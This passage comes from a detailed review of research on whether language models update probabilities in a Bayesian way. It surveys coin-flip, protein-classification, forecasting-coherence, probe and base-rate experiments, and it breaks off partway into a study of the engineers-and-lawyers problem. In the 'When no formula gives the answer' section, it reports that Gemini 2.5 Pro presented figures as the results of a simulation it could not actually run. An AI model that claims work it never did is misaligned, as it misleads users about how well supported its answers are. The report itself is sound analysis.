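In *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), a prompt replicating an experiment on people describes two bingo cages. Cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, and Cage B holds three of each. The experimenter rolls a ten-sided die, uses Cage A on a 1, 2 or 3 and Cage B otherwise, and draws six balls with replacement, getting three N and three G. The prior odds for Cage A are 3/7, or 0.43. The probability of drawing these balls in a given order is (2/3)³ × (1/3)³ = 0.0110 from Cage A and (1/2)⁶ = 0.0156 from Cage B, so the likelihood ratio is 0.70. The posterior odds are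 0.43 × 0.70 = 0.30, so the posterior probability of Cage A is 23%.

This prompt contains every number the calculation needs. Other experiments leave out the prior or the likelihoods, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Coin flips

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that small open models assigned to the token "heads" for a biased coin. The models, released in 2023 and 2024, included Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and answered without reasoning. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning still gave heads roughly 60% to 80% regardless of the stated value, and instruction-tuned models improved mainly when it was 0% or 100%.

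Showing the models coin flips improved their predictions more than stating the coin's bias. Three flips considerably improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, although 100 did not make them fully accurate. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models' errors came mostly from poor priors and that their updates broadly followed Bayes' rule.

Their own measurements suggest that the second half of that conclusion is too generous. They showed the models 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the rest from a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. They then fitted a version of Bayes' rule that gives less weight to older flips. At each flip, this rule multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by a discount factor γ and adds the new result. Ordinary Bayesian updating, for a coin whose bias doesn't change, has γ = 1. The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31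 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B.

Even Mistral's γ of 0.91 is far from 1, because the latest flip ends up with a share of 1 − γ of the total weight. This share is 9% for Mistral and 69% for Gemma, compared with about 1% for a coherent forecaster who has seen 100 flips of a fixed coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 20 times in a row and then tails once. A forecaster who began by considering every bias equally likely should give the next flip a 91% chance of heads, but one with Gemma's γ of 0.31 would give it 31%.

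Giving old flips less weight is reasonable if the coin may change, as it did in this experiment. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) takes this view, attributing prediction errors mainly to a wrong model of the situation rather than to faulty updating. The models were given lists of flips but weren't told that the bias was fixed, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

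Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, drew all 100 flips from one coin and described it to the models as having an unknown bias. They tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and read the answers from token probabilities with no reasoning step. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

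The prompt did not state that prior, but the prior has little effect after 100 flips. The prompt gave the running totals of heads and tails, so a good answer required only one division. Most models adjusted their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, which looks like conservatism, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%, which looks like over-reaction.

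The error also depended on how the flips were grouped into messages. Qwen 2.5 3B was off by 26 percentage points on average when each flip came in its own message, by 15 when they came ten at a time, and by 18 when all 100 came together. The flips and totals were the same in each case, so at least part of the error comes from how the model handles conversations.

### Identifying a viewer, then predicting a rating

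In many real problems, the hypothesis is a step towards a prediction, as when a doctor identifies a disease in order to predict what will happen to the patient. Samanta and colleagues tested the prediction step with film ratings. They sorted real viewers into four types, making up 12%, 18%, 28% and 42% of the population, and gave the models each type's share and its average rating for 50 films. The models then received one viewer's ratings of those films and had to identify the viewer's type and predict their rating of another film. Labels replaced the titles so that the models couldn't use knowledge of the films.

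The table shows how far the models' probabilities were from the Bayesian answers, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 100 when they do not overlap.

| Model | Distance for viewer type | Distance for new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56 | 50 |
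| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 53 |

Larger models came closer to the right answer about the viewer but mostly ended up further from it about the rating. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as a gap between inferring something and using the inference.

The ratings column is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the prompt left out how each type rates the new film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distribution of those ratings. A model could therefore identify the viewer's type perfectly and still not know what such viewers think of the film. Some models predicted ratings more accurately when the prompt named the type they had found most likely, which is better evidence that they had left information unused. The gains were modest, and not every model improved.

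A medical task without an exact posterior gave a similar result. As a patient described symptoms, the strongest models put about 80% probability on the patient's true way of reporting them, such as exaggerating or playing them down. But their judgments of the case's urgency hardly improved over the conversation.

### Proteins with invented names

In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal state every prior and every likelihood in the prompt. Their ProteinWorld is a set of artificial worlds with made-up vocabulary, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Each world has eight classes of protein, each with eight attributes. In the simple version, the attributes are independent and follow bell curves, and the prompt gives the mean and variance of each attribute for every class. Six experiments are available, each revealing the exact value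 of one attribute. The model receives the prior and the results so far and writes out a probability for every class. Each class is the correct answer once in each of the five worlds, which makes 40 runs.

In a smaller example of the task, four classes have equal priors, and an experiment returns −1.47 for an attribute called the Helix-Torsion Index. The bell curve for the class Xylocorein has its mean at −0.78 and a height of 0.354 at −1.47. The curve for Nebulase has its mean at 0.94 and a height of 0.012 at the same point. The other two classes are practically impossible. The likelihood ratio of Xylocorein to Nebulase is about 29, so Xylocorein should get a posterior probability of 96.7% and Nebulase 3.3%.

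Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 model, gave 64.3% and 35.7% with its reasoning mode off. It chose the right class and correctly ruled out two others, but it put the odds between the remaining two at 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. With reasoning on, it calculated the height of each curve and reached the correct figures exactly.

Filbry and colleagues measured such errors by the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the Bayesian one, which was 0.46 bits when the model answered without reasoning. They chose the direction of KL divergence that penalizes giving zero probability to a hypothesis that is still possible. If the model gives zero to a class whose correct probability is 26%, that adds almost 5 bits, even though they replace zeros with one in a million. This penalty suits sequential evidence because no later result can raise a probability of zero.

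Without reasoning, all five models tested drifted far from the correct posterior within a few experiments. The three models from 2026 (Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen-3.6-35B) often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. The two from 2024 (Qwen-2.5-32B and Phi-4) did no better than guessing.

These errors could also lead to poor choices of experiment, because before each step a program selected the experiment expected to be most informative given the model's current probabilities. A Bayesian agent ran its own search for the same protein. By the end, every model without reasoning gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the Bayesian agent did.

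With reasoning on, the three newer models had a divergence close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model reached its reasoning limit before finishing. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute, since models that already had the right answer kept checking it for thousands of tokens.

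In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of reasoning on simpler problems. They gave three 2026 models 100 problems, each with four possible answers, a stated prior, stated likelihoods and one piece of evidence. Another 100 problems had no evidence, so the models only had to convert counts into a prior. The table gives the average error of the models' probabilities, in percentage points.

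| Model | No evidence, no reasoning | Evidence, no reasoning | Evidence, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.1 | 17.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.1 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.5 | 15.0 | below 0.01 |

The first column shows the error before any evidence, which helps separate failures of updating from other mistakes. Qwen3.5-4B was already off by 13 points at that stage, so much of its error may come from trouble with fractions. Qwen3.8-27B was nearly right about the prior and went wrong mainly when evidence arrived. The averages leave out unusable responses, which probably explains why Qwen3.5-4B named the most likely answer in only 82 of the 100 problems despite its small error with reasoning.

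Duan and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options in a single step, without written reasoning. On the problems without evidence, it always picked the most likely option, so a check of its choices alone would have found no mistakes, but it gave that option 89% on average when the correct figure was 36%.

### When no formula gives the answer

ProteinWorld also has a hard version, in which attributes depend on one another through squares and other nonlinear functions, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several attributes at once. The likelihood of a result is an average over all the attribute values a protein might have, and no formula gives that average. The standard solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random proteins of each class and averages the probability of the result over them.

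Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that reasons before answering. The table shows its answers, in percent, for an example with four classes and two experimental results.

| Class | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, simulation forbidden | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36 | 10 | 55 | 37 |
| Glycorectin | 22 | 1 | 45 | 21 |
| Luminase | 16 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
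| Somatoplexin | 26 | 85 | 0 | 27 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. It could not run one, but it reported results as if it had. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average attributes of each class and ruled out two classes whose correct probabilities totalled 42%. Gemma-4-31B identified that it could not run code and went straight to an approximation, without inventing a simulation.

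When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct program with a million random draws per class. Its answers differed from the reference by little more than a percentage point, which is about what random sampling would produce. Across all runs, using code brought both the divergence and the gap in final success close to zero. So Gemini had already identified the right calculation but had trouble carrying it out without code.

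The invented simulation is the more worrying result for anyone using such a model, because an answer of 85% attributed to a simulation looks better supported than a guess. Only someone who knew that the model could not run code would have reason to doubt it.

### Twenty Questions

Filbry and colleagues' other task was Twenty Questions, with 40 target animals. The model generates the candidate animals itself, and the true likelihood of a "yes" for each animal and question is unknown. The researchers therefore took the likelihoods from the model, so the task tests whether its probabilities are consistent with one another, not whether they are correct.

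For each candidate animal, the researchers asked the model in one prompt whether the animal fitted all the answers so far. In separate prompts, they asked what the answer to each question would be for that animal, then multiplied the probabilities. Suppose only a zebra and an okapi are left after ten questions. If the model gives each answer a probability of 100% for the zebra and 90% for the okapi, the okapi's product is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the zebra's probability should be 74%. If the model instead rates the okapi a 90% fit overall in the single prompt, the zebra's probability is only 53%.

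Without reasoning, the same five models failed this test too, and again lost at least 30 points of final success. The weakest model almost never found the animal. Reasoning reduced the divergence for all three newer models, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one in ProteinWorld, where the researchers used stated probabilities throughout. Here they used token probabilities for models without reasoning and stated probabilities for models with it, so some of the improvement may come from the change in how they measured probabilities.

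Reasoning also removed the advantage of having separate software do the calculations in this game. In BED-LLM, a framework published in 2026, a model proposes the animals and the questions and judges how likely an answer is for one animal at a time. Ordinary software combines those judgments and calculates how informative each question would be. When the three newer models reasoned and played without the framework, they found the animal about as often as with it, and sometimes more often.

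### Separate chats and single chats

A set of probabilities can be incoherent before any evidence arrives. Filbry and colleagues checked for this using questions about future events from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. They tested three rules with ten scenarios each:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- A stricter condition cannot be more probable than a looser one.
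- Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer.

Breaking any of them exposes a forecaster to a Dutch book. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro on a low reasoning setting, Gemma-4-31B with reasoning, and Qwen-2.5-32B without reasoning.

When each question was asked in a separate chat, the models violated the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35% chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% chance of no such action. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of holding at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of holding at least 75%. When the related questions were asked in one chat, violations fell sharply for all three models, to 10% of the scenarios for Gemini and one scenario out of 30 for Gemma.

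The high violation rates exaggerate the problem somewhat. The researchers did not turn off the randomness in the models' output and counted any difference as a violation, so a one-point gap counted as much as Gemini's total of 123% on Taiwan. Some pairs of wordings also differ in meaning. For example, Qwen gave 70% to courts blocking a set of postal ballot restrictions and 60% to courts striking them down, which counted as a violation even though a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

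The low rates also need careful interpretation because, as Goldstein acknowledged, a model can calculate from earlier answers in the same chat. After writing 35% for a blockade, it can write 65% for no blockade, whether or not 35% was a sensible estimate. Anyone who wants coherent revisions should keep the earlier probabilities in the chat, because reasoning alone did not make separate chats agree.

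### From stated likelihoods to ordinary prose

Success in ProteinWorld may depend mostly on arithmetic. The prompt supplies the prior, the likelihoods and the full list of results, and the model has to identify the formula and apply it. The prompt also gives the original prior each time, so the model can calculate the posterior from scratch without revising its earlier answers. The simple version cannot reveal double counting because its attributes are independent.

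News stories don't come with likelihoods. Suppose a forecaster who gives a factory a 20% chance of closing reads that its owner has stopped hiring apprentices. If this is 1.5 times as likely at a factory about to close as at one that will stay open, the probability should rise to 27%. If it is four times as likely, the probability should rise to 50%. Both updates satisfy Bayes' rule. The difficult part is judging the ratio, which the exact tasks give to the model.

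Leaving the numbers out of the prompt requires the model to make that judgment, but it also makes the correct posterior less certain. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) calculated exact posteriors from a list of 86 million short computer programs. In their standard prompt, they tell the model only that one fixed program produced the data, not which programs are possible or how probable each one is. They warn that a gap from their reference "cannot be read as irrationality", since the model may have updated correctly from a different prior.

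In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested models on problems closer to ordinary language. They had a language model write short stories, for example about a sports competition with a few known results, and turn each story into a program that calculates a posterior for questions such as how strong a player is. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were further from these posteriors than those of Llama-3-8B, a far weaker model from 2024 that answered without reasoning. If the posteriors are right, skill at exact problems does not carry over to these stories. But the stories leave out how much a win reveals about a player's strength, so Gemini may have made different assumptions that were just as reasonable. One way to avoid this problem is to ask a model for its own likelihoods and check its posterior against those.

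## Experiments that compare a model's updates with its own stated probabilities

Experimenters ask a model for the prior probability of a hypothesis, for the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and separately for a posterior. They then compare that posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the other three numbers.

Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to a factory closing. It also assigns a 60% probability to the owner stopping apprentice hiring if the factory is about to close, and 15% if it is going to stay open. The probability that hiring stops is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.24, and the implied posterior probability of closure is 0.12/0.24, or 50%. If the model's estimate is 35% after it reads that hiring has stopped, that is 15 percentage points below what its own probabilities imply. In log-odds, its likelihood ratio of 4 implies a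 rise of 1.39, but its estimate rose by 0.77, a little over half as much.

This test doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. If open factories actually stop hiring apprentices 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the correct posterior is 33%. A model that answered 50% would still pass, because that answer follows from its own stated probabilities, even though it is wrong about the world. A failed test doesn't show which number is wrong. The model that answers 35% may have updated too little, or it may have updated sensibly and overstated its likelihoods when asked for them.

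### When a likelihood is zero

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, compared updates by GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) with the models' own stated probabilities. The models answered in a fixed format without written reasoning. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model gave the probability that the man was the doctor, then revised it after learning that the man (in other runs, the woman) had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. Each model completed 420 runs, each in a single conversation.

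Both models almost always estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. This implies a posterior of 100% whatever the prior, and any other posterior is infinitely far from that in log-odds. Yet when Claude gave its likelihoods last, its median posterior was 95%. From even odds, 95% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19, which makes sense only if some nurses do perform surgery or the report might be wrong. The question about likelihoods didn't account for the possibility that the report was wrong.

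When Claude gave the likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%, as implied by the 0% likelihood it had already stated in the conversation. Consistency depended heavily on whether the earlier answers were in the conversation, as it did with the forecasting questions that models answered in one chat or in several. The 294 people who had done the same task in an earlier experiment allowed that some nurses perform surgery, and their posteriors were close to what their own numbers implied.

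### Size, and a conclusion that reversed

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, kept the questions apart by using a fresh copy of the model for each, and read the answers from token probabilities. GPT-4o wrote their test items in ten categories, such as novelists. In one item, someone has been discussing literature, the candidates for their favourite author include Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that they prefer reading "social observers". The researchers took three readings from each model:

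- The prior odds are the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is", divided by the probability of "William Shakespeare" in the same place.
- The likelihood ratio is the probability of "social observers" in a text that has already named Austen, divided by its probability in a text that has named Shakespeare.
- The posterior odds are the same as the prior odds, except that the text now mentions the taste for social observers before it comes to the author.

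Comparing the candidates in pairs means that nobody has to list every author in the world. The researchers also asked for names with the same number of tokens, so that neither would score lower just for being longer. They then calculated two quantities for each pair:

expected update = log likelihood ratio

observed update = log posterior odds − log prior odds

The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* (BCC) is the correlation between a model's updates and its likelihoods across 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and opening remarks. It is 0 if the two have no linear relation, and 1 if the updates rise in perfect proportion to the likelihoods.

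The models came from five families: GPT-2 (2019), Pythia (2023), and Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 (all 2024). All were base models, trained only to predict text, with no reasoning step. The table shows two sizes from each family. The slope is the average observed update per unit of expected update, and the last column is the share of updates that went in the expected direction.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Right direction |
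|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 64% |
| Pythia | 12 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Falcon 3 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Across all the models tested, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. The oldest family also has the smallest models, which alone could produce this correlation, but the BCC also rose with size within families, with one exception among the GPT-2 models. The best model in the table still updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

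In an earlier version of the same project, Imran and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They used a *Bayesian Coherence Error*, the average squared difference between expected and observed updates, and found that larger models were less coherent by that measure. They offered several explanations, including the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". In the later version, they attribute the result to the measure instead.

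An invented example shows how the two measures can disagree. Each model sees four pieces of evidence, and the updates are in log-odds:

| | Expected updates | Observed updates | Correlation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | +0.2, +0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.32 | 0.025 |
| Large model | +4, +2, −2, −4 | +2, +1, −1, −2 | 1.00 | 2.5 |

The small model hardly distinguishes between the hypotheses and gets the direction of the update wrong half the time, but its error is a hundredth of the large model's because its expected and actual updates are both tiny. In the extreme case, a model that gives every token the same probability has an error of zero, because its expected and actual updates are both zero.

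The correlation can also miss updates that are consistently too small. The large model gets a perfect 1.00 although it always moves half as far in log-odds as its likelihoods require. From even odds, the strongest piece of evidence should take it to 98%, but it reaches only 88%.

A fairer comparison divides each model's error by the error it would have made by never updating. The small model then scores 1, no better than ignoring the evidence, and the large one 0.25. Imran and colleagues didn't calculate this ratio, but it follows from their correlations *r* and slopes *s*, leaving aside any constant offset:

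relative error = 1 − 2*s* + (*s*/*r*)²

It falls from the smaller to the larger model of each family in the table: from 0.84 to 0.65 for GPT-2, from 0.77 to 0.55 for Pythia, from 0.66 to 0.56 for Falcon 3, from 0.57 to 0.47 for Llama 3 and from 0.56 to 0.46 for Qwen 2.5. So the later conclusion about size doesn't depend on using a correlation. Imran and colleagues suspect that an error measure also explains why a 2023 study found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

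The slopes are harder to interpret. All of them are below 0.5, which could reflect strong conservatism or noise in the measured likelihood ratios on the horizontal axis, since such noise also lowers the slope. If half the variation in those ratios came from accidents of wording, a perfectly coherent model would have a slope of 0.5. The slopes were lower for evidence to which the models assigned lower probability, which is consistent with noise because long, unusual sentences leave more room for such accidents. Other experiments on the size of updates have had mixed results.

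Bayes' rule also may not have to hold here, because the likelihood and the posterior come from different kinds of text. The likelihood comes from a text that names the author and then describes the taste, while the posterior comes from one that does the reverse. The people who write these texts may differ. Someone who opens with "I prefer reading social observers" may be leading up to a surprising name. A model that predicted text perfectly would reflect such differences and score worse for it. I doubt this is the main reason the slope is 0.4, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

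### When breaking Bayes' rule gives better answers

The Apple paper *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) scores models by an *information processing gap*, which is how far a model's update deviates from the Bayesian one. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the paper measured this gap as a KL divergence, using four fixed hypotheses and the model's own priors and likelihoods.

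The idea goes back to Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 described any method of updating as an "information processing rule" that turns a prior and a likelihood into a posterior. Zellner compared the amount of information that comes out with the amount that went in. The difference is the average, weighted by the stated posterior, of

log [ stated posterior × P(evidence) / (prior × likelihood) ]

For the model that answered 35% about the factory, the gap is 0.35 × log₂(0.084/0.12) + 0.65 × log₂(0.156/0.12), or about 0.07 bits. Bayes' rule makes the fraction inside each logarithm equal 1, so its gap is zero. In this sense it processes information optimally, although *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that this special status depends on Zellner's choice of measure. The gap takes the prior and the likelihoods as given, so it is zero for Bayes' rule even when errors in them carry over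 into the posterior.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often performed better on the task than an exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is *misspecified*, meaning it doesn't match how the evidence arises.

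In the factory example, if the true likelihood ratio is 2, the correct posterior is 33%. The model's incoherent answer of 35% is then only about 2 points too high, while the 50% that follows from its own likelihoods is about 17 points too high. Replacing the model's answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from those likelihoods would make the forecast worse.

Their inference is broadly sound. If a model's prior and likelihoods were correct, no answer based on the same evidence could have a better expected Brier score than the implied posterior. So if a heuristic consistently scores better than that posterior, something in the calculation is wrong, but not necessarily the likelihoods. The prior may be wrong, or the calculation may multiply likelihoods for pieces of evidence that overlap.

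A model's stated probabilities may also fail to capture what it knows. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* reports that models have information relevant to a decision that their stated probabilities leave out. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. For example, a model may rarely need to estimate how often healthy factories stop hiring apprentices, and the figure it gives on request may have little to do with how it judges such news. In that case, its understanding of the world could be better than its stated likelihoods.

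To separate these explanations, researchers could replace the model's likelihoods with correct ones and check whether the exact calculation then does better. The ProteinWorld results give a partial answer, since newer models with reasoning on came very close to the correct posterior when the prompt stated every likelihood. Those models, at least, probably have more trouble judging the evidence than combining the numbers.

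Statisticians can compensate for unreliable likelihoods by *tempering* them, which means raising each one to a power below 1. This is the same as setting *b* below 1 in Grether's equation. With a power of 1/2, the model's ratio of 4 becomes 2, and the factory forecast becomes the correct 33%. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* reports that small transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single explanation when prompts differed from their training data, and suggests that this may help them as tempering does. Some apparent conservatism may therefore be useful when a model's likelihoods are unreliable.

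That defence doesn't cover every departure from Bayes' rule. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system that searches for surprising scientific findings, reports a case where a model received experimental evidence about a hypothesis it had strongly believed. Its direct answer fell to 51%, as if it had ignored its prior. When a program combined the prior with the model's judgments of the evidence, the result was 74%. The paper gives this as a reason to do the calculation outside the model. But it compares the two figures only with each other and not with the truth, so the example shows that the model neglected its prior but not which answer was more accurate.

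### Beliefs read from a model's internal state

If a model's stated numbers poorly reflect what it has worked out, its internal activity may reflect it better. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with Llama 3.1 70B (2024), Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B (both 2025). The models played games with hidden information and chose their moves without writing out their reasoning.

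In the simplest game, an opponent of one of two types repeatedly chooses A or B. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, each A doubles the odds that the opponent is the first type, a rise of 0.69 in log-odds, and each B cuts them to a third. The other games were a version of poker, in which the models had to infer an opponent's card, and The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know a secret word and the others try to identify that player.

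The researchers obtained the models' beliefs by asking for them directly and by training a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts the hidden fact from the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a move. They calculated the BCC for both sets of beliefs. Unlike Imran and colleagues, they took the likelihoods from a model of the game, so a low score can mean that the language model misjudged the evidence or contradicted itself.

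In early rounds, the updates from the probes were much closer to Bayesian than the stated ones. Both became less Bayesian as the games went on, which would not happen with a coherent forecaster. The BCC of the internal beliefs fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the simple game and by turn 3 of the other two. For Llama in the simple game, the slope began near 1 and then fell, so the model updated by about the right amount at first and by too little later.

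The probes have an advantage over the stated answers because the researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, so a probe might do some of the inference itself. To check, the researchers trained the same kind of formula on the raw information in the prompt, and it did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type. The network had therefore probably done most of the inference. The probes alone don't explain the decline, because the stated beliefs, which involve no probe, also got worse.

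A possible cause is how the network stores the history. In round 15, the probes could recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's internal state most easily, and the middle ones least easily. If the network loses information about older moves as new ones arrive, each change in belief reflects both the new evidence and the loss of some old evidence.

The models played poorly despite their better internal beliefs. In about 95% of the simple games, the best response to the belief decoded by the probe would have earned more than the model's actual play. Acting on the stated beliefs would also have earned more, so poor reporting of beliefs can't fully explain the poor play.

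### When the evidence changes the weights

All these models received their evidence in a prompt. In an early study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) supplied the evidence through training instead. They trained 60 small language models from scratch on an artificial language whose sentences only state how two of 200 objects are ordered. The models filled in a missing word without any reasoning, and the study treated the probability a model gave to that word as its belief.

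Betz and Richardson's set-up doesn't require likelihoods. Before a model learned a new fact, they measured the probability it gave to other statements when the fact preceded them in the text. Bayes' rule requires the model to give those statements the same probabilities once it has learned the fact and the fact no longer precedes them.

The new fact contradicted something all the training texts had agreed on. When the models learned it while also training on texts they had generated themselves, they came to accept it fully, and their other beliefs moved towards the values that Bayes' rule requires. But their conditional probabilities also moved, when they should have stayed fixed. It is as if a forecaster had promised to go from 20% to 50% on hearing that the factory had stopped hiring, but then settled on 40%, with or without a reminder of the news. The forecaster's current answers agree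 with each other but not with the earlier promise. Betz and Richardson called their models "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". Models that trained on the new fact alone did far worse, because they accepted it but their other beliefs became incoherent.

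## Experiments on the weight given to the prior and to new evidence

Imran and colleagues found that pre-trained models updated their probabilities less than half as much as their own likelihoods implied. In other experiments, models updated more than twice as much as they should have, or gave the prior almost no weight. Grether's equation can describe all these results with two weights, *a* for the prior and *b* for the evidence, but it doesn't predict what the weights will be.

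Uninformative evidence helps to distinguish the weight given to the prior (*a*) from the weight given to new evidence (*b*), because a low *a* still pulls a forecast towards 50% while *b* has no effect. If a model's probability crosses 50%, a low *a* can't fully explain the change, so the model must be treating the evidence as informative. Several experiments on language models include uninformative evidence, usually for some other purpose.

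### The mammography problem

In the best-known base-rate problem, the task is to estimate the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. In a common version, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the mammogram is positive for 80% of them and for 9.6% of the others. Out of 1,000 women, 8 have cancer and test positive, and about 95 test positive but don't have cancer, so the probability is 8 out of 103, or 7.8%.

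Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave a version of this problem to GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023, then repeated the test in August and added GPT-4. None of the three models had a reasoning mode, though they could show their working. GPT-3.5 used Bayes' rule correctly in March but answered incorrectly in August. Bard gave the base rate as its answer in March, and both Bard and GPT-4 answered correctly in August. When Talboy and Fuller removed the numbers from the question but still asked for a number, all three models failed. The GPT models answered with the share of women who have cancer, and Bard answered 80%, the share of cancers that the test detects.

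Those wrong answers are opposite errors. Repeating the base rate gives the test result no weight, so *b* is 0. With the figures above, answering 80% corresponds to an *a* of about 0.16, close to complete base-rate neglect.

These results are dated, and the puzzle was a weak test even in 2023. Textbooks and articles have reprinted it for decades, so a model can reproduce the formula, or only the answer, without being able to use a base rate in other problems. The puzzle also has only one prior and one likelihood ratio, so it can't be used to estimate *a* and *b* separately.

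Leaving the numbers out of a question removes the familiar cues, but the question may then have no definite answer. Another of Talboy and Fuller's questions describes a shy, helpful man named Steve and asks which of five professions he has. All three models chose librarian. Talboy and Fuller count this as bias because the question gives no base rates, which they think makes the professions equally likely. But the description provides some evidence, and the models presumably know roughly how many people do each job, so the right answer depends on figures the question doesn't give.

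### Base rates stated in the prompt

Problems with new numbers keep models from relying on memorised answers. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) adapts a set of psychology experiments for language models. In one task, a wheel of fortune selects one of two urns, and someone draws a coloured ball from it. The researchers varied the wheel and the mixtures of balls to estimate the weights that models give to the prior and to new evidence. Their main comparison covers seven models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 1 and Llama 2 70B, all answering without reasoning.

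All seven models gave the wheel much more weight than the ball. Suppose the wheel gives urn A a 30% chance, and the ball is four times as likely to come from urn A as from urn B. The correct probability of urn A is 63%, but a forecaster who gives the ball half its proper weight (*b* = 1/2) says 46% and picks the less likely urn. The seven models still scored well overall, so a model can score well with badly chosen weights. Coda-Forno and colleagues scaled each weight so that the average person scores 1, so their comparison doesn't show how far either weight was from the Bayesian value. Asking the models to reason step by step improved their answers.

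The opposite error appeared when the evidence was a description of a person. In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) first gave fifteen models problems that stated every number needed. The strongest models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better than people, while weaker ones often made arithmetic mistakes. They then gave six of the strongest, none with a reasoning mode, a variant of Kahneman and Tversky's engineers and lawyers problem. In this version, psychologists have described 100 professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, or the reverse. The model receives one description, picked at random, of a man called Jason and has to estimate the probability that he is a computer scientist.

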